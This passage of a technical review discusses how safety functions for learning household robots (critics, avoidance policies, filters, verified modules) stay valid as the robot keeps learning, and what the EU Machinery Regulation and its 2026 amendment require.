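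Another answer is to add new classes when a danger appears. SafeGate asks the user to write a template, and Obi and colleagues report that the request appeared when it should. They do not report whether users wrote good templates, which is a lot to ask of an ordinary user. In the system by Wu and colleagues, the inspector proposes new rules and another model reviews them before they join the library. The team tested this on 50 scenes in five groups of ten, with no prior training on those scenes. People judged the final plan to be both safe and complete in 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 scenes of successive groups. With so few scenes, these figures do not show a reliable improvement, and even in the best group half the plans failed.

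When a danger fits no class, the robot's usual fallback is to stop or ask for help. But to stop safely, it still needs information about what it is carrying. Tsai and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot arm holding water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees.

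## What happens to the safety functions when the robot keeps learning?

Engineers normally test a safety function on a robot that has stopped learning, but a robot in a home may keep learning. After a month of practice, the soup robot might find a faster path around the kitchen table, with sharper turns than any its engineers tried when they tested the spill function. Whether their tests are still valid depends on which part of the robot has changed.

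| What keeps learning | What can stay valid | What engineers need to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task policy | Rules whose proofs allow for any command | Critics that depend on the task policy's behaviour, the rates of takeovers and accidents, and the hazard list if there are new tasks |
| The avoidance policy as well | The hazard list and the conditions that must hold | All of the above, plus where the avoidance policy can still rescue the robot, when it must take over, and whether it conflicts with other safety functions |
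| The risk estimate as well | The hazard list and any fixed limit that does not use the estimate | All of the above, plus missed dangers, false alarms and the threshold |

Rules like those from SMOF remain the most reliable when the task policy changes, because they are proved to hold even if the policy always takes the worst possible action. The test that Kiemel and colleagues used on their robot arm is nearly as reliable, since it checks whether a frozen avoidance policy could still bring the arm to safety. But the accident rate can vary greatly between tasks, as it did for their arm.

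A safety critic like the one in Recovery RL goes out of date sooner, because it predicts what will happen if the robot keeps behaving as it did in training. In the earlier example, the risk estimate for driving into a bend was 0.073. Suppose the new task policy enters the bend in the same way but then speeds up while the soup is sloshing, which raises the chance of the soup reaching the rim from 40% to 70%. The correct estimate for entering the bend is now 0.128, but the old critic still gives 0.073, so with a threshold of 0.1 the robot is still allowed to enter the bend.

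If the avoidance policy is also learning, even its improvements need checking. A collision function that learns to brake harder will do better in collision tests, but it will also make a robot carrying soup spill more of it.

Updating the risk estimate is also difficult because a spill function that works well prevents the spills its critic needs to learn from. If the critic trains only on recent trips, almost all of them safe, it can lose what it learned from the deliberate spills in the workshop. Engineers would need to keep the recordings of those spills in the training data and test every new version of the critic on them.

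### Credit for someone else's action

Takeovers can also damage the task policy's learning. Reinforcement learning makes an action more or less likely depending on the reward that followed, which assumes that the policy in training chose the action.

Suppose the soup starts to slosh and the avoidance policy slows the robot down. The soup arrives without spilling but late, so the reward is lower than expected. If the training procedure treats slowing down as the task policy's own choice, it makes the task policy less likely to slow down the next time the soup sloshes, even though the takeover worked.

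To correct for data from another policy, statisticians usually weight each action by how much more or less likely the policy in training was to choose it. This fails if the avoidance policy always picks the same action in a given state, because the weight then requires a probability density that does not exist.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, solve this by leaving the avoidance policy's actions out of the update but keeping their consequences. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in the task policy $\pi_\theta$, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the safe region, the set of states in which the task policy has control. The direction in which to adjust $\theta$ is

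$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_t \mathbb{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right) r(\tau)\right],$$

where $J_{\text{mix}}$ is the expected reward of both policies working together and $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a run $\tau$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 inside the safe region and 0 outside it.

The formula follows from the probability of a whole run, which is a product with one factor for each action and one for each resulting state. A small change in $\theta$ affects only the factors for actions that the task policy chose, so only those appear in the sum. But $r(\tau)$ includes everything that happened during a takeover. If the robot enters a bend too fast and loses time while the avoidance policy slows it down to settle the soup, the lost time counts against the decision to enter the bend, not the decision to slow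 down.

The theorem covers an avoidance policy that does not depend on $\theta$ and takes over in a fixed set of states. In Recovery RL, the switch also depends on the action the task policy proposes, so the theorem does not apply without modification.

### Learning to need fewer takeovers

The formula trains the robot to do well with its protection switched on, which is not the same as being safe alone. Daneshmand and colleagues prove a limit on the difference:

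$$|J_{\text{alone}} - J_{\text{mix}}| \le \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\beta$ is the share of time, discounted by $\gamma$, that the task policy would spend outside the safe region if nothing stopped it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is informative only if $\beta$ is below 1%.

Two further changes to the training reduce the robot's dependence on its avoidance policy. The robot earns no task reward during a takeover, and training discounts later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 20-step takeover therefore reduces the value of the rest of the run by about 18%. The task policy also learns to imitate the avoidance policy, but only from takeovers that succeeded.

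The researchers tested the method on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner; Ant, a four-legged robot; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The avoidance policy, which had learned beforehand to stand and stabilise each robot, stayed frozen. The table gives the average number of falls during training over ten runs. The last row, estimated from the paper's ratios, adds the falls that happened while the avoidance policy was learning.

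| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no avoidance policy | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Adapted version of Recovery RL | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| Lagrange multiplier on falls | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| SafeExplorer, including falls in earlier training | about 180 | about 18,800 | about 6,200 |

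SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with ordinary training. Including the earlier falls lowers these factors to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. The larger factors are a fair comparison if engineers already have a good avoidance policy or can reuse one for many tasks, but not if they have to train one for a single task on a real robot.

The two constrained methods each train one policy with a limit on falls, so their results bear on whether to use a constraint or a separate avoidance policy. On HalfCheetah and Ant, at least one of them had about as few falls as SafeExplorer, and far fewer when falls from earlier training are included. But they earned less reward, and on the Go1 they far exceeded their limit. Constrained Policy Optimization had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode and finished at 0.96.

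### An avoidance policy that often fails

The avoidance policy was unreliable on Ant. In a test starting from states that a trained robot had reached, it succeeded 70% to 91% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the other two robots. With the adapted version of Recovery RL, Ant fell more often than it did with no avoidance policy. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute this to a cycle in which the robot relies on a rescue that often fails, so it keeps returning to dangerous states and never learns to avoid them.

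SafeExplorer reached the target reward on Ant in all ten runs. Versions without selective imitation reached it in at most two, so correcting the formula alone was not enough. When the avoidance policy was switched off after training, the robot fell 90 times in the evaluation, compared with 939 times for the robot with ordinary training, because it had learned much of the recovery skill itself. The Go1 still relied more on its avoidance policy, which controlled about 5% of steps at the end of training.

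On another simulated robot, Walker2D, weak avoidance policies caused about three times as many falls as having none and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often an avoidance policy succeeds before training anything with it. All their results come from simulation. They also concern a single class of risk, so they do not show what happens when several avoidance policies interrupt the same learner.

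### Training around a filter

A safety filter that corrects actions slightly, without taking over completely, creates a different problem for learning. Suppose the filter limits the soup robot to 0.1 m/s near a person. Whether the task policy outputs 0.5 m/s or 1.0 m/s, the robot drives at 0.1 m/s and earns the same reward. Training therefore doesn't push the policy towards the safer speed, and the policy may keep outputting unsafe speeds indefinitely.

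Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a softer version of the filter during training. In this example, it would turn a proposed speed $a$ above the limit $L$ into

$$L + \frac{a - L}{1 + \kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 4$, a proposal of 1.0 m/s becomes 0.28 m/s and one of 0.5 m/s becomes 0.18 m/s, so the two remain distinct during training. The exact filter still determines how the robot moves. Another change to training keeps the updates for several robots consistent with what would help the team.

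They tested the method in nine simulated scenarios in which three carriers moved a shared load through gates and corridors.

| Training | Collision steps per 1,000 | Tasks completed | Loads dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 127.5 | 67.3% | 16.0% |
| Filter added | 1.9 | 59.3% | 37.4% |
| SAGE, with the same filter | 0.5 | 71.0% | 20.8% |

Adding the filter nearly eliminated collisions but more than doubled the number of dropped loads, which shows that a safety function for one class of risk can increase another. SAGE undid most, but not all, of the increase in dropped loads. Robots using SAGE also completed more tasks than the unfiltered robots, but the gain is small compared with the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that SAGE restored performance than that it improved it.

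The trained policies still proposed an unsafe action 14.2% of the time, so the filter has to stay on after training. Even with the filter on, some collisions remain, because it guarantees safety only for the movement its model predicts. Li and colleagues also had two humanoid robots carry a board and other loads with a person. Those trials show that the system can run on real robots, but they did not include a version without the new training.

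### Limits that move during training

Safety limits can be so strict that a robot can't try anything useful, or so loose that it falls. SafeExplorer starts with a small safe region and enlarges it on a fixed schedule. In *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Bonn, Elnagdi (2026) instead uses a second learning agent to adjust the limits. Based on the robot's surroundings, this supervisor changes the settings of a filter that plans a short distance ahead. Elnagdi reports that the robot was less overcautious than with a fixed filter, and that the filter failed to find a solution less often.

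A supervisor like this changes the safety function itself, so checking only its starting values is not enough. Engineers could limit the range of values the supervisor can set for each limit and check the whole range in advance. For the soup robot at 1.0 m/s, the range for the braking distance would start at the 1.57 m calculated earlier for hard braking. The supervisor could learn to brake earlier in a crowded kitchen but should never be able to set a shorter distance at that speed.

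Elnagdi's thesis also describes a learned regulator that scales down the task policy's actions when cost critics predict danger. The regulator needs less computation than planning ahead, but its protection depends on whether the critics' predictions are correct.

### A part small enough to verify

Another option is to let the large model keep learning and freeze a small module that makes the final decision. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents a version called FEARL. A large controller interprets images and instructions and condenses them into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small safety module receives these numbers and the readings from dedicated safety sensors, then chooses the action. The module has two layers of 32 units, which is small enough for existing verification software to analyse.

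Each safety property has the form

$$s \in \mathcal{R}_{\text{danger}} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the module does not choose a forbidden action, for every } z,$$

where $s$ is the sensor reading, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{danger}}$ is a set of dangerous readings and $z$ is the list of numbers from the controller. The words "for every $z$" matter most for a robot that keeps learning. Where the property holds, it holds whatever the controller has learned or misunderstood. Engineers could therefore retrain the controller and keep the old verification, as long as they left the safety module unchanged. In the experiments the two parts often trained together, and any change to the module would require a new check. Those checks took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes.

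The researchers verified simple movement rules. In an indoor task, a wheeled robot with 11 distance beams had five rules, such as not driving forward when the middle beams measure less than 0.2 m. The outdoor task had ten rules to keep a four-legged robot inside its area. The software certified 78.9% of the possible inputs for one indoor version, 91.2% for another that used an off-the-shelf vision–language–action model, and 82.7% for the outdoor robot. The certificate is statistical and gives 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region breaks a rule. Outside that region, a separate program checks each action while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones.

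With this program active, none of the simulated robots broke a rule. But the robot with the off-the-shelf model completed 68.2% of its tasks, down from 80.1%, even though the program replaced only about 1% of its actions. In 18 runs on a real robot, the collision rate was zero with the program on and 27.8% with it off, and the success rate was 61.1% either way. Eighteen runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 15%.

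A verified rule covers only the situations its wording describes. The forward rule applies when all three middle beams are short, so a thin table leg that blocks only one of them would not trigger it. The rules can also conflict. The indoor robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward, but it has no stop action. If obstacles are close on both sides, the five properties together forbid all three actions. Separate safety functions can produce the same kind of conflict, but here it arises within one small network.

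Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only dangers that such sensors can measure. It could not verify a rule against putting a glass near the edge of a table. One network in the module has to satisfy every property, so the module isn't a set of separate safety functions.

### What European law allows

The European Union's main law on machine safety is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz (2023), a maker of safety equipment. The older Machinery Directive applies until then. A 2026 amendment changed other parts of the regulation but not the 2027 date.

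The Regulation permits learned safety functions. Its list of safety components includes those "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". But the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, explains that an outside body must assess these components before they go on sale. Manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves.

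It also restricts what the robot may learn after sale:

- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
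- Safety software must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year.

A task policy can therefore keep learning, but only within the job the manufacturer defined. A robot that serves soup could learn a faster route to the table, but not learn to carry soup down the stairs. An avoidance policy or a risk estimate could also keep learning if the manufacturer can show that no permitted change would create a hazardous situation. Showing this is much easier when the robot adjusts a distance that has a fixed minimum than when it updates a neural network without restrictions.

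The risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended learning. An unplanned change that creates a new hazard or increases a risk can count as a "substantial modification" if it requires certain new protective measures. This gives manufacturers a reason to specify the limits of the learning in advance.

The law requires manufacturers to identify hazards and estimate their risks, but the requirements for control systems do not prescribe a separate safety function or avoidance policy for each hazard. Separate functions fit this procedure well, because the manufacturer can link each one to the risk it reduces, and users must be able to test safety functions where applicable. The requirements can still conflict. Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command, and nothing the machine holds may fall or fly out. If a robot is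 carrying soup, an abrupt stop could satisfy the first requirement but violate the second by spilling the soup.

The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before sale. Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial adviser, argues that it does, because the behaviour evolved during training. This interpretation is not a ruling, but if it is right, even a frozen spill critic would need outside assessment.

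### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changes how the Machinery Regulation fits with the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Machinery would otherwise have had to meet the technical requirements of both laws. EUROGIP's analysis of the change, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, explains that the machinery law will now handle these requirements. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers may have to work with the existing rules on self-evolving behaviour for more than a year and a half after January 2027, before the detailed ones apply.

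The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety function. An AI system has one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only automates a task or improves performance does not qualify, even inside a dangerous machine. A separate spill critic clearly has a safety function, unlike a policy that only delivers soup. A single policy that learned to do both is harder to classify, and much depends on how the manufacturer describes its purpose.

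Technical guidance on safety-related functions that use AI is also still developing. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, describes the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 as the first basis for developing and controlling such functions. It sets out risk factors, methods and processes, but as a technical report it offers guidance, not requirements that a manufacturer can certify a robot against.
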